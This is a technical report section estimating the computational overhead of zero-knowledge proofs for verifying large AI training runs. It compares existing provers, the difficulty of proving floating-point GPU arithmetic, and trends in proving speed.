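Kaizen's network takes about fifteen times as many operations per image as the rule of six operations per parameter predicts. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at many positions in each image.

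Much of Kaizen's overhead of 11 million comes from measuring it against an A100 GPU rather than a CPU. A large CPU server might manage 10^12 useful operations per second, over a hundred times fewer than an A100. Compared with training on that server, Kaizen's overhead would be about 90,000 and DeepProve's about 1,400. DeepProve's developers reported that proving was 24 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary inference. A forecast should use the GPU comparison, because nobody would train a frontier model on CPUs.

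VFT, the fine-tuning system by Akgül and colleagues, can't support an estimate of ω0 because Xia and colleagues list the size of its underlying model as not reported. It takes 16.8 seconds per step with small adapters and 31.2 seconds with adapters twice the size, but without the model size we can't tell whether this is a big advance on VeriLoRA. If the model had 7 billion parameters and ran on the listed two to four GPUs, the overhead would be between about 70 and 270. With a much smaller model, it could be in the thousands.

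Attestable, a startup, announced $20 million in seed funding in August 2026 and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical. Xia and colleagues list its speed as 53 tokens per second on a single H100 for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company calls its benchmarks alpha results and says they have two temporary limits, a window of 16,000 tokens and the rounding of matrix products to integers.

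At 53 tokens per second, the H100 proves 3.3×10^12 operations per second, while in ordinary training it would perform about 4×10^14. The overhead is therefore a factor of about 120, or about 240 against 8-bit arithmetic, which is arguably the fairer comparison because the prover works on 8-bit integers. Comparing the prover with an H100 generating a single text would misleadingly show almost no overhead, because generation requires reading all 62 gigabytes of 16-bit weights from memory for each token, which limits it to about 54 tokens per second. The near match with 53 may be a coincidence, or generation speed may limit Attestable's figure, in which case the proof itself takes less than 120 times as much computation as the operations it proves.

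The bigger uncertainty is what the proof covers. A proof that omitted softmax, normalization and rounding, or covered only some of the layers, could take far less computation than a complete one. If independent checks confirmed that the proof covers every operation in every layer, Attestable would be the best evidence available. Without that confirmation, its figure can only support an optimistic estimate.

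### Why tiny models mislead

The three largest factors in the table come from the three smallest models, mainly because part of the proving cost doesn't depend on how much work the model does. In zkDL, Sun and colleagues measured a proving time of about 0.85 seconds per training step for batches of 16, 32 and 64 images. A batch of 64 takes four times as much ordinary arithmetic as a batch of 16, so the overhead factor drops from 110,000 to 28,000 with the same prover. The proving time probably stays constant because the prover has to handle ten million weights and as many gradients at every step, while 64 images produce only about half a million layer outputs.

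Small proofs also leave much of the GPU idle. When Sun and colleagues proved the operations one after another, proving a step with 64 images took 49 seconds. Combining the operations within each step cut this to 6.2 seconds, and combining 16 steps cut it to 0.84 seconds.

Other provers have fixed overhead for other reasons. In *NanoZK* (2026), proving one part of a transformer layer takes about 6.3 seconds whether the layer is 64 or 768 numbers wide, although the wider one requires 144 times as much arithmetic. The proof system sets aside the same number of constraints for both, and the small model leaves most of them unused. Fixed overhead also raises the proving time per token for short inputs. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), lengthening the input to two GPT-2 models from 4 to 32 tokens multiplies the proving time by only about 1.8, so the time per token falls by more than three quarters.

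These effects can raise the measured overhead to a factor of a million. When Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on a GPU, proving a 270-million-parameter model on 64 tokens took 270 seconds, about 980,000 times as long as the computation alone would take at 40% utilization. With 1,024 tokens the factor was 290,000. In an informal 2026 experiment, proving a single output token took over a million times as long as the forward pass. The experimenter used tiny models and short inputs, and about a factor of ten came from proving the chip's exact floating-point arithmetic. Multiplying the cost of a frontier run by such a factor would give an estimate hundreds of times too high.

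Measured slowdowns can also be too low, because ordinary software spends most of its time on overhead when the job is tiny. Xia and colleagues tested VeriDP, a prover for a privacy-preserving kind of training, on a model with 17 parameters and found a slowdown of only 92 times. Without the proof, a training step took over a millisecond, nearly all of it software overhead, since the arithmetic would take well under a microsecond.

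Overhead also falls as model size increases within a single system. In *zkLLMPoT*, the overhead factor falls from about 15,000 at 125 million parameters to 1,200 at 13 billion. Only results for models with billions of parameters should therefore count towards ω0, even though this excludes every system that has proved full training.

### From one pass to a whole run

The remaining results cover forward passes and LoRA steps, so they need some adjustment to estimate the overhead of pretraining. VeriLoRA takes about as long to prove the backward pass as the forward pass, and proves the update in under a fifth of a second. Full training adds the gradients of all the weights, but these come from matrix products, which sumcheck proves efficiently. The backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so if its proof takes one to two times as long, the overhead for a full step is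 two thirds to one times that of the forward pass.

Committing to new weights at every step should add little proving time to a large run, provided that one commitment can serve the whole batch. zkLLM takes 986 seconds to commit to 13 billion weights, compared with 803 seconds for the forward proof of one 2,048-token text. Committing to AdamW's two running averages as well would bring the total to about 3,000 seconds. But a large run makes only one update per batch, and a batch of 15 million tokens contains about 7,300 such texts. Their forward proofs take 5.9 million GPU-seconds, so the commitments add about 0.05%. At frontier scale, pretraining would therefore have almost no extra overhead compared with fine-tuning.

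The overhead should stay roughly the same for models larger than 13 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has 31 times as many parameters as the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and does 31 times as much arithmetic per token. The number of most intermediate values per token grows only about tenfold, because it depends on the model's width and number of layers. The number of attention scores per token grows about fortyfold, because Meta trained the model mostly on texts of 8,192 tokens and attention compares every token with all the others. If proving time is proportional to the number of values, the overhead factor would be between a third and 1.3 times the 13-billion-parameter figure. Training on much longer texts would raise it.

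The least certain part of the overhead is combining the proofs. Fifteen trillion tokens make about 7 billion texts of 2,048 tokens, and a regulator can't check 7 billion separate proofs. For a VeriLoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the developers report that checking takes about 2 seconds, and Xia and colleagues measured 40 seconds at 2,048 tokens. The step itself takes 0.46 seconds without a proof, so checking every proof separately would take more computing than repeating the training.

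Combining similar operations first, as zkDL does, cuts the checking time per step from 6.3 seconds to 0.19 when one proof covers 1,024 steps. Recursion could then compress what is left. Kaizen has demonstrated recursion for training, but only on its 10-million-parameter network, so any estimate of recursion's overhead for a large language model is a guess.

### What nobody has proved yet

The full-training proofs in the table cover image classifiers with about 10 million parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is about 40,000 times larger. No system in the table has proved pretraining of a transformer with even a billion parameters, in which AdamW updates every weight. Nor has any covered a mixture-of-experts model or a reinforcement learning stage, or combined a million training steps of a large model into a single proof.

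The provers for large models also use fixed-point arithmetic, which rounds every number to the same spacing. Gradients vary widely in size, and Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether proof-friendly formats preserve accuracy in training as well as in inference. If they don't, a developer will have to prove the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic.

### A range for ω0

For a full proof in fixed-point arithmetic, reasonable values of ω0 are 200 (low), 2,000 (central) and 20,000 (high).

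The central value starts from the geometric mean of the three results for 13-billion-parameter models (380, 1,200 and 1,900), which is about 950. Multiplying by the price correction of 1.6 for training on H100s gives roughly 1,500. Rounding up to 2,000 leaves some room for combining the proofs. Accounting for the backward pass could lower the figure by as much as a third, but that seems a poor reason to choose a lower value while nobody has proved a full training step at this scale.

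The low value assumes that Attestable's result holds for complete layers and that its method extends to training, so that its overhead of 120 to 240 would carry over almost unchanged. That is possible, but the figure comes from a company's early benchmark of a different task. The high value takes the slowdown of 8,000 from the independent run of zkLLM, then multiplies it by 1.6 to account for the price of newer chips and by 1.5 for combining the proofs.

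These are judgments about a system that doesn't exist, and the true value could lie outside the range. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million, so its proof would cost $38 billion today at the central value. Across the range, it would cost between $3.8 billion and $380 billion. Timing the proof of one complete AdamW step, on a billion-parameter transformer with a batch of several hundred thousand tokens, would narrow this range more than another faster proof of inference would.

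## How much more it costs to prove the GPUs' own floating-point arithmetic

The range of 200 to 20,000 for ω0 applies to proofs of a fixed-point copy of the training run. The GPUs compute in floating point, mostly in the 16-bit format BF16 and partly in the 8-bit format FP8. Proving that arithmetic directly is possible in principle, but published estimates imply an overhead of around ten billion.

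### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so large numbers lie further apart than small ones. When a GPU multiplies BF16 matrices, it usually adds up the products in FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2^24, or 16,777,216, FP32 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and the result of a three-number sum depends on the order:

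(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In other words, floating-point addition isn't associative. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the same example for 64-bit numbers, where the problem starts at 2^53. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and can combine their partial sums in a different order each time. The same program can therefore produce slightly different results on the same chip.

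Fast proofs of matrix products depend on rearranging sums, and Freivalds' check is the simplest case. To test whether C = AB, the verifier draws a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, far less work than multiplying two matrices. For the integer matrices in the earlier two-by-two example and r = (1, 2), A(Br) and Cr both equal (18, −16). If the prover had written −8 instead of −9 in C, Cr would be (18, −14) and the check would fail.

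Now let A be the single row (1, 1), and let B have the rows (16,777,216, −16,777,216) and (1, 0). The GPU returns C = (16,777,216, −16,777,216), because rounding drops the 1. With r = (1, 1), Cr is 0. But Br is (0, 1), so A(Br) is 1. The check rejects C even though the GPU worked correctly. Sumcheck fails on floating-point results for the same reason.

The obvious fix is to accept small rounding differences. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes a version of Freivalds' check with a tolerance, tested on three kinds of chip in FP32. For large matrices, the check adds less than 1% overhead to the multiplication. But in tests, it never detected a change to a single entry that was smaller than the tolerance, because a change that small looks like ordinary rounding. *TAO* (2025) uses a similar idea for whole networks, with a separate error bound for each type of operation. Neither method produces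 a cryptographic proof, and *TAO* describes proving native FP32 GPU code at scale as currently impractical.

### An overhead of ten billion

Without a shortcut, the prover has to check every multiplication and addition separately. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates how much computation this takes. It proposes proving only random samples of a run, but its figures also show how much computation a full proof would take.

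The unit of work is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two BF16 numbers and adds the product to a running FP32 sum. The prover splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, all of which are integers. Proving that it multiplied the digits and added the exponents correctly takes about 30 to 50 constraints. Proving the addition to the running sum takes another 40 to 60, because the prover must shift one number to line up with the other, add them and round the result by the official rule. The total is about 90 constraints, with a plausible range of 50 to 150.

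Matrix products took relatively little computation to prove in fixed point, but they account for over 99% of the constraints in this floating-point proof. Activation functions become easy to prove, because BF16 has only 65,536 possible values and one table can list the correct output for each.

Peigné and colleagues assume that one GPU can prove about 10^6 constraints per second. They call both figures estimates, plan to measure them, and warn that the speed may be optimistic for this kind of constraint. An H100 at 40% utilization performs 4×10^14 operations per second, or 2×10^14 multiply-accumulates, so

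proved per second = 10^6 / 90 ≈ 1.1×10^4

ω = 2×10^14 / 1.1×10^4 ≈ 1.8×10^10

With 50 to 150 constraints per multiply-accumulate, ω lies between 1×10^10 and 3×10^10, about nine million times the central estimate for fixed point. If overhead shrinks threefold each year, closing that gap alone would take more than 14 years.

The assumed speed is probably too low for a specialized prover. Peigné and colleagues took it from the performance of RISC Zero, which can prove the execution of any program. A prover built for one task can be much faster, as *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) showed for language model inference in integer arithmetic. For 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, its prover commits to about 6×10^11 values and finishes in 398 seconds on one GPU, or about 1.5×10^9 values per second. Committed values are similar enough to constraints for a rough comparison. If a specialized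 prover could handle floating-point constraints at that rate, ω would fall to about 10^7. Nobody has built such a prover, so a forecast for exact floating-point proofs should use 10^10 as today's overhead and 10^7 as an optimistic alternative.

Using fewer constraints would help less. Peigné and colleagues ask whether better circuit design could reduce the count to between 30 and 50 constraints per multiply-accumulate, which would lower ω by a factor of two or three. Even with one constraint per multiply-accumulate, ω would still be 2×10^8 at the speed they assume.

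### Llama 3.1 405B, recounted

Meta's run used 3.8×10^25 FLOP, or 1.9×10^25 multiply-accumulates. At 90 constraints per multiply-accumulate, a full proof has 1.7×10^27 constraints and takes 4.8×10^17 GPU-hours. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, it costs $1.3×10^18, roughly ten thousand times the world's annual economic output. A specialized prover as fast as *Sable* would cut the cost to about $900 trillion.

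Peigné and colleagues give a much higher count for one training step on 2,048 tokens, 5.5×10^18 constraints without sampling. This doesn't seem to fit their own assumptions. Six operations per parameter per token are three multiply-accumulates, so the step should need

3 × 4.05×10^11 × 2,048 × 90 ≈ 2.2×10^17 constraints

This is 25 times fewer. The formula leaves out the attention scores, but at this length they add only about 2%.

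The paper's count for a single matrix product supports the lower figure. It lists the product that computes one layer's attention queries at 5×10^13 constraints, which is correct for a 16,384 by 16,384 weight matrix. The whole model has as many parameters as 1,500 such matrices, and each is used in three products per step, one forward and two backward. Multiplying these 4,500 products by 5×10^13 constraints gives 2.2×10^17 again. The published total would fit a batch of about 50,000 tokens.

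Because of this error, starting from the published total would put ω at 4×10^11. The error also inflates the benefit of sampling. Peigné and colleagues report a factor of 82,000, but the recount gives about 8,600. Both the published total and the recount are for a small slice of a real step.

### Proofs that tolerate small errors

Losing the shortcut for matrix products adds more computation than any other part of the problem. For the query product above, Freivalds' check needs about 3.4×10^8 multiplications, while checking every entry needs 5.5×10^11, or 1,600 times as many. For a full batch of 15 million tokens, the ratio is about 8,000. A similar shortcut for floating point would therefore remove three to four of the seven orders of magnitude between 10^10 and the fixed-point estimate.

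*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) is a large step towards one. In its version of sumcheck, g(0) + g(1) only has to match the previous claim to within a tolerance δ, and the numbers can be real or complex instead of elements of a finite field.

The tolerance gives a prover with a false claim a new way to cheat, by making the error a little smaller in every round until it is below δ. Bitan and colleagues limit this with results from approximation theory, which show that if a low-degree polynomial is large somewhere, it can't be tiny at most of the points the verifier might draw. If the original error Δ is much larger than δ, the prover is very unlikely to shrink it below δ.

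For a sum of 2^30 products, though, Δ has to be 2^111 times δ for the verifier to catch a cheat even half the time, and 2^227 times δ to bring the chance of a successful cheat below one in a billion. An honest prover's messages must therefore be precise to between 111 and 227 bits below the smallest error the verifier wants to catch. FP32 has only 24 bits of precision, so the prover would have to combine several machine words for each number. That takes away much of the hoped-for speed, since 227 bits is nearly as wide as the field elements in the older, slower proof systems. However, the prover needs this precision for far fewer operations than the matrix product contains.

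Bitan and colleagues left two problems open: a commitment scheme that stays secure with approximate values, and an extension from single sums to whole computations. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) supplied the extension in November. Its protocol covers circuits with many layers of additions and multiplications and has a zero-knowledge version.

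This method isn't yet practical for training. The precision sufficient for the security proof grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. For a circuit with 1,000 layers and 2^60 operations, the main term of the bound is about a million bits, not counting an unstated constant. Less precision might be enough in practice. The zero-knowledge version also requires communication nearly proportional to the length of the secret input. For Llama 3.1 405B, the weights alone are 810 gigabytes, so the proof would lose the shortness that makes it useful to a regulator.

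Even with better mathematics, a proof with a tolerance shows only that each result was close to correct, so a dishonest developer can introduce errors within the tolerance. This hardly affects a claim about training compute, because small errors in the results don't change the number of operations. It could matter for a claim that nobody tampered with the model, since a developer could push the weights slightly in a chosen direction at each of a million steps.

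Peigné and colleagues considered keeping the check exact by rewriting every floating-point number as a very long integer. These integers would be too large for the prover's 31-bit field, so each operation would take about 121 times as much computation. That might be worthwhile to get Freivalds' check back, but the exact product would still differ from the GPU's result because the GPU rounds after each addition. They consider it an open question how to prove that chain of roundings efficiently.

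### Training in integers

The difficulty disappears if the GPUs add integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, so Freivalds' check and sumcheck work on the actual computation. Peigné and colleagues point out that H100 and B200 chips can already multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in 32 bits. No frontier developer pretrains a model entirely this way, though. The move to FP8 doesn't remove the difficulty, because adding FP8 products still involves floating-point rounding.

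Integer sums can overflow. The product of two 8-bit integers can reach 2^14, so a 32-bit sum can safely hold about 131,000 products. That is enough for the forward pass, where the length of each sum is the model's width. The gradient of a weight is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, possibly 15 million, so the developer would have to add it up in blocks. The proof must also rule out overflow in its own field, because an equation that holds only modulo the prime would let a prover change the result without detection. Solberg therefore attaches a bound to every equation.

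It is not known how much accuracy a frontier-scale model would lose if it were trained in integers. The evidence from inference is mixed. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to integers and compared it with the BF16 original. The two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, and the integer version's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. Integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

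These losses come from converting a finished model. A model trained in integers from the start could adapt to the coarser numbers, but its training would also have to represent gradients, which inference doesn't involve. Xia and colleagues add that the format has to give identical results on different hardware, or the proof might not describe the computation that ran. Forecasters would learn a lot from training a model with a few billion parameters in integers and comparing it with a BF16 run on the same data.

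### Proving a fixed-point copy

A developer could also train in BF16 as usual and prove a fixed-point version. This works well for inference because the developer can serve that version to its customers, so the proof covers exactly what they receive. The overhead of proving is falling quickly. Solberg's prover takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. He also describes FlashProve, a new system from Anthropic that proves 111 tokens per second on one H100 for a model that uses 16 billion parameters per token. That is an overhead of about 110 times.

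Both results are below the low estimate of 200 for ω0. They cover only inference, and Solberg's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so they don't establish the overhead of training. But they make the lower half of the range more likely than it seemed from the older provers.

A fixed-point copy is less satisfactory for training. A tiny rounding difference in the first step slightly changes the weights, later steps build on that change, and after a million steps the copy and the original run can produce quite different models. The proof would then be about a model the developer never meant to release. Peigné and colleagues reject fixed-point copies for training because they think the proof should cover the operations the GPUs performed.

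The developer could get around this by releasing the fixed-point model. The extra training run would double the ordinary compute bill, which is a small part of the total while the proof costs hundreds of times as much, but a large part as the overhead approaches 1. By then, training in fixed point from the start would be cheaper. The developer could instead restart the comparison at every step, by proving that the fixed-point update from the committed BF16 weights lands close to the next committed weights. Differences then can't build up, but the proof would again allow small manipulations.

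### The price of reproducible training

An exact floating-point proof also requires the developer to repeat the computation bit for bit, because storing all the intermediate values isn't realistic. Peigné and colleagues would have the developer commit to six arrays per layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, these amount to about 35 gigabytes per 2,048 tokens, or some 270 million terabytes over the whole run. The developer therefore has to recompute the arrays when making the proof, and they must match the original commitments.

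Proving the GPUs' own floating-point arithmetic means fixing the order of every addition during training, which slows training down. Peigné and colleagues measured the slowdown for Llama 7B on eight H100s. It was 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Nearly all of it came from the backward pass of attention, which the fixed order alone slows by 23 to 82%. Ordinary matrix products added only about 0.8%.

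A slowdown of a few percent is small next to an overhead in the thousands, but it matters when the affordability limit is strict. With β = 0.1, a slowdown of 8.2% leaves only 1.8% of the training budget for the proof itself, which delays the date by about a year and a half if overhead shrinks threefold each year. With β = 1, the effect is negligible.

The measurements cover only one way of dividing the work, in which each GPU stores a slice of the weights and fetches the rest as needed. Large runs usually add tensor parallelism, which splits each matrix product across several GPUs and sums the partial results at every layer. Above 128 megabytes, the fast method for this sum on GPUs within one server doesn't give repeatable results. The two repeatable settings that Peigné and colleagues found lose 64% and 89% of the bandwidth. They estimate that the faster one could lengthen a step by 6 to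 10%, but elsewhere they expect little effect because the GPUs can compute while they communicate. They haven't tested it in a complete training run. A custom routine with a fixed order of addition might avoid the loss, since the number of GPUs and the message size don't change during a run.

Even a fixed order doesn't guarantee a match. Different types of chips add and round differently, so each type needs its own set of constraints. Hardware also makes silent errors, about one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have somewhere between a hundred and a thousand of them, and any one could make an honest developer's proof fail unless the developer found the error and repeated the work from that point.

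## How fast better algorithms and software lower the overhead, and where that could stop

The waiting-time formulas depend on a, the yearly gain from better algorithms and software, which equals g when chips help training and proving equally. Published results suggest that a is about 3, but they cover less than three years, and much of the improvement came from one design change that can't be repeated. The overhead probably also has a floor, because the number of values a prover has to handle makes it hard to get far below 1. That floor would rule out a full proof with β = 0.1.

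### Small models: GPT-2

Several groups have proved GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, so their results are roughly comparable. ZKML (2024) compiles a model into a circuit for a general-purpose proof system. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) says existing systems either couldn't handle language models or were very inefficient, and presents a prover designed specifically for them. Starting a trend line at ZKML would assume that the gain from switching to specialized provers could recur every year, so zkGPT is the better starting point.

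zkGPT takes 21.8 seconds per proof. Xia and colleagues infer from the matrix sizes that a proof covers 32 tokens, which makes 0.68 seconds per token. DeepProve, posted about ten months later, needs 0.34 or 0.47 seconds depending on the machine. A third system, zkAgent, needs about 0.30 seconds according to the latest version of its paper and 0.40 according to the version before. From zkGPT to DeepProve the cost per token fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2.0, or 1.6 to 2.3 per year. All three systems ran on CPUs, and zkGPT's was the oldest, so the gain from software alone is smaller.

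*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain of 20 to 60 times over earlier work. The upper figure is consistent with treating zkGPT's 21.8 seconds as the time to prove a single token, which is about 63 times DeepProve's 0.34 seconds. That comparison is reasonable for text generation if zkGPT has to start a new proof for every generated token. In pretraining, one proof covers the whole text, so the smaller factor applies.

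### Large models

For models with billions of parameters, Solberg divides the proving time by both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The table extends this measure to two more systems. Values are in picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and for mixture-of-experts models they are based only on the parameters each token uses.

| System | Date | Parameters | Tokens per proof or batch | GPU | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
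|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | spring 2024 | 13B | 2,048 | A100 | 30.2 |
| Attestable | August 2026 | 31B | 16,000 | H100 | 0.42–0.61 |
| *zkLLMPoT* | October 2026 | 13B | 512 | A100 | 19.6 |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | 16B used | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 0.56 |
| Sable | November 2026 | 32.5B | 4,096–16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.48–0.75 |

Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM and came out about 2.6 years later, which is a speedup of 4.1 to 5.0 times per year before correcting for hardware. But Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100, a higher clock speed, and only slightly more memory bandwidth. Dividing by 3.5 is a rough compromise between these differences, and leaves a speedup of 11 to 18 times from algorithms and software, or 2.5 to 3.0 times per year.

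Comparing overhead factors gives a similar result. Each factor compares a prover with ordinary training on a chip of the same generation, which removes most of the effect of hardware progress. The overhead fell from about 1,900 for zkLLM to about 110 for FlashProve, a factor of 3.0 per year. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports a slightly lower overhead for FlashProve, 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary 8-bit server needs to read the same prompt.

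*zkLLMPoT* hardly fits this trend. It came two and a half years after zkLLM and proves a model of the same size on the same type of GPU, but it is only 1.5 times faster per token, a gain of 1.2 times per year. The fastest systems differ from zkLLM in their basic design. zkLLM uses 256-bit numbers and elliptic curves, while Sable and FlashProve use 31-bit and 64-bit numbers and commit by hashing. Much of the gain since 2024 probably comes from this change, and the eightfold reduction from 256-bit to 31-bit numbers can't be repeated.

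### How far to trust these slopes

Each series has only a handful of points, so its slope depends heavily on which ones are included. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM themselves, it took about 107 picoseconds per parameter and token. Starting from that figure would raise the chip-corrected slope from 2.5–3.0 to between 4 and 5. Ending the GPT-2 series with *NanoZK* (March 2026) would make progress look negative. According to noze, its developers project about 68 seconds for each GPT-2-sized block on a GPU. At that rate, GPT-2's 12 blocks would take almost 14 minutes, compared with 22 seconds for zkGPT the year before.

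Comparing speeds on different hardware can exaggerate progress. A 2025 preprint reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Attestable's 53 tokens per second would be 8,000 times faster, but the older figure is for a single CPU core. noze rightly says that the ratio does not measure progress. Gailly and colleagues raise DeepProve's speed from 174 to 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines, which shortens the wait without necessarily lowering the cost.

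Sable's proofs also differ from zkLLM's in that they aren't zero-knowledge. This probably accounts for little of the speedup, because FlashProve is zero-knowledge and about as fast as Sable. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a compiler from the company Succinct that adds zero knowledge to proof systems of Sable's general type with about 3% more proving work. VEIL's thirty pages of security arguments haven't been peer-reviewed yet.

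Proof size matters more. zkLLM's proofs are under 200 kilobytes, while Sable's are 135 to 346 megabytes for the model in the table. Proofs that large make recursion even more important for a training run. Solberg estimates that the first layer of recursion would add about 10% to the work of producing a proof, but has built only part of that layer. If the estimate holds up, recursion is much less of a problem than it seemed with the older training provers.

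Security levels vary too. Sable's designer calculates a chance of about 2^−103 that a false statement passes, and 30 of those 103 bits come from a computational puzzle that a cheating prover must solve for each attempt. Some fast code also leaves out checks. In the public zkLLM code that Xia and colleagues tested, a proof still verifies after someone changes only the weight values. Adding the missing check would take extra time.

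Developers mostly publish when they have beaten an earlier result, so a trend line through published results overstates the rate of improvement. The fast results are all for inference, so there is no trend line for full training.

### What happened with Ethereum

Outside AI, several companies compete to prove that each new block of transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain, follows the rules. They use general-purpose provers such as RISC Zero. In December 2025, the Ethereum Foundation reported that the cost of proving a block had fallen 45-fold in about a year, and that the time had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds.

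A factor of 45 is far above anything in the AI series. It shows how quickly costs can fall when well-funded teams compete on a shared benchmark, which AI provers still lack. But a general-purpose prover starts out very wasteful because it simulates a processor one instruction at a time, and developers can remove much of that waste by writing dedicated circuits for common operations.

In *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time*, Oshitani compared RISC Zero with SP1, another general-purpose prover, on four gaming GPUs. RISC Zero was about 12 times slower than SP1 on one common hash function and about 10 times faster on another. He thinks this is probably because each prover has dedicated circuits that the other lacks. Adding a dedicated circuit could therefore realistically make proving an operation ten times faster, but each operation can get that gain only once.

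AI provers already use sumcheck for matrix products, which is equivalent to having a dedicated circuit, so their costs are unlikely to fall 45-fold in a year for the reason Ethereum's did. The comparison with Ethereum is closer for proofs of the GPUs' own floating-point arithmetic, because the overhead estimate of ten billion for these proofs assumes RISC Zero's speed.

### What software engineering alone can remove

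Xia and colleagues tested how much faster zkLLM becomes if programmers improve the code and leave the proof system alone. They made four changes and timed the proof of one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 tokens:

- Keeping the prover running, so that it doesn't restart for each stage, saved 2.3 seconds.
- A different algorithm for the elliptic-curve sums, usually the faster one, added 1.3 seconds because many of the sums were too small to benefit.
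- Computing the witness in integers throughout added 2.2 seconds.
- Keeping intermediate values on the GPU and off the disk saved 1.3 seconds.

Together they cut the proving time from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. The first change had already cut the total waiting time, including start-up, by 18%. The third change saved time on a second server, although it had added time on the first. Xia and colleagues stress that this one sequence of changes does not establish a limit on what better software could achieve.

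Solberg had more success with a newer prover, Sable. In early versions, the GPU often waited for the CPU. Removing most of these waits cut the time for a test proof of eight layers from about 23 seconds to 16. Recording the GPU's instructions for one layer and replaying them for the others, along with some smaller changes, then cut the time for a proof of all 64 layers from 134 seconds to 101. Together, the two steps make the prover about 1.9 times faster. On texts of 16,384 tokens, the replay saved only 1% because the GPU was already busy nearly all the time.

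Before building Sable, Solberg predicted its speed by counting every operation and calculating how long each would take at the hardware's rates. The finished prover took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as the central prediction. That gap shows roughly how much time better engineering could still save in this design. Solberg also compared three of Sable's core routines with a leading outside library and concluded that switching to the library wouldn't make the prover faster overall.

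Engineering can therefore lower a design's overhead by perhaps a factor of two, and further reductions require a better design. Overhead can keep falling by a factor of 3 per year for many years only if researchers regularly find new ideas.

### Counting the values that a prover can't avoid

Sumcheck adds about n² operations to a matrix product that takes n³, which is negligible for large matrices. The remaining overhead comes from the values that the prover has to commit to, such as the rounded outputs of each product and the results of each non-linear function. Counting these values gives a rough floor for the overhead. The count here, for Llama 3.1 405B, is this report's own estimate.

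The model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and the feed-forward part of each layer is 53,248 numbers wide. For each token, one layer produces at least:

- six vectors of 16,384 values (the inputs to the layer's two halves, the queries, the attention output and two updates of the running state)
- 2,048 values for the keys and values used in attention
- four vectors of 53,248 values in the feed-forward part

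That makes about 313,000 values per layer, or 39 million for the whole model. The backward pass produces a gradient for each value, which brings the total to 79 million per token.

Attention scores add to this count. Each of the model's 126 layers has 128 attention heads, and each head computes one score per pair of tokens. In a text of 8,192 tokens, each token attends to about 4,096 others on average, so the model computes 66 million scores per token, or 132 million values with their gradients. This brings the total to 211 million values per token.

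Training takes 6 × 4.05×10^11, or about 2.4×10^12, operations per token. This is about 31,000 operations per committed value if the count of committed values excludes attention scores, and about 11,500 if it includes them.

As a check, the same count for the forward pass of Qwen2.5-32B gives 143,000 values per token per layer, excluding attention scores. Sable commits to between 225,000 and 250,000, partly because it must also commit to what each rounding step discards. The count is meant as a floor, and it underestimates what a prover of this kind commits to by a factor of about 1.6.

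### From values to an overhead factor

To convert the count into time, we assume memory bandwidth is the only limit. An H100 can move about 3.35×10^12 bytes per second. A committed value takes 4 bytes, and the prover has to write it, encode it, hash it and go over it again for sumcheck and lookups. We guess that an excellent prover would need 100 bytes of memory traffic per value in total.

training: 2.43×10^12 / 4×10^14 = 6.1 milliseconds per token

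proof, without attention scores: 79 million × 100 / 3.35×10^12 = 2.4 milliseconds

proof, with attention scores: 211 million × 100 / 3.35×10^12 = 6.3 milliseconds

The floor for the overhead factor is therefore about 0.4 without attention scores and about 1.0 with them.

Current provers are well above this. Sable takes about 6.6×10^−10 seconds for each value it commits to in its longest proof. If it proved training at that speed, the overhead for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 30, accounting for the larger number of non-attention values in training. Perfect engineering, as defined by Solberg's cost model, would lower the overhead to about 19, and getting from there to 1 would require new algorithms.

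An overhead of 30 is far below the range of 200 to 20,000 for ω0, because ω0 describes what people can do with existing training provers. Nobody has built a training prover like Sable, and computing gradients might need wider numbers than inference does. But the gap suggests that developers can lower the overhead of training a good deal with techniques that already work for inference.

Provers may not be able to run as fast as memory bandwidth allows. Xia and colleagues measured the core routines on an A100 and found that simple sumchecks were limited by integer arithmetic while using only 31 to 59% of the bandwidth, and that lookups used at most 5%. But some large steps in Sable use 83 to 88% of memory bandwidth, so a well-designed prover can come close to the limit in some steps.

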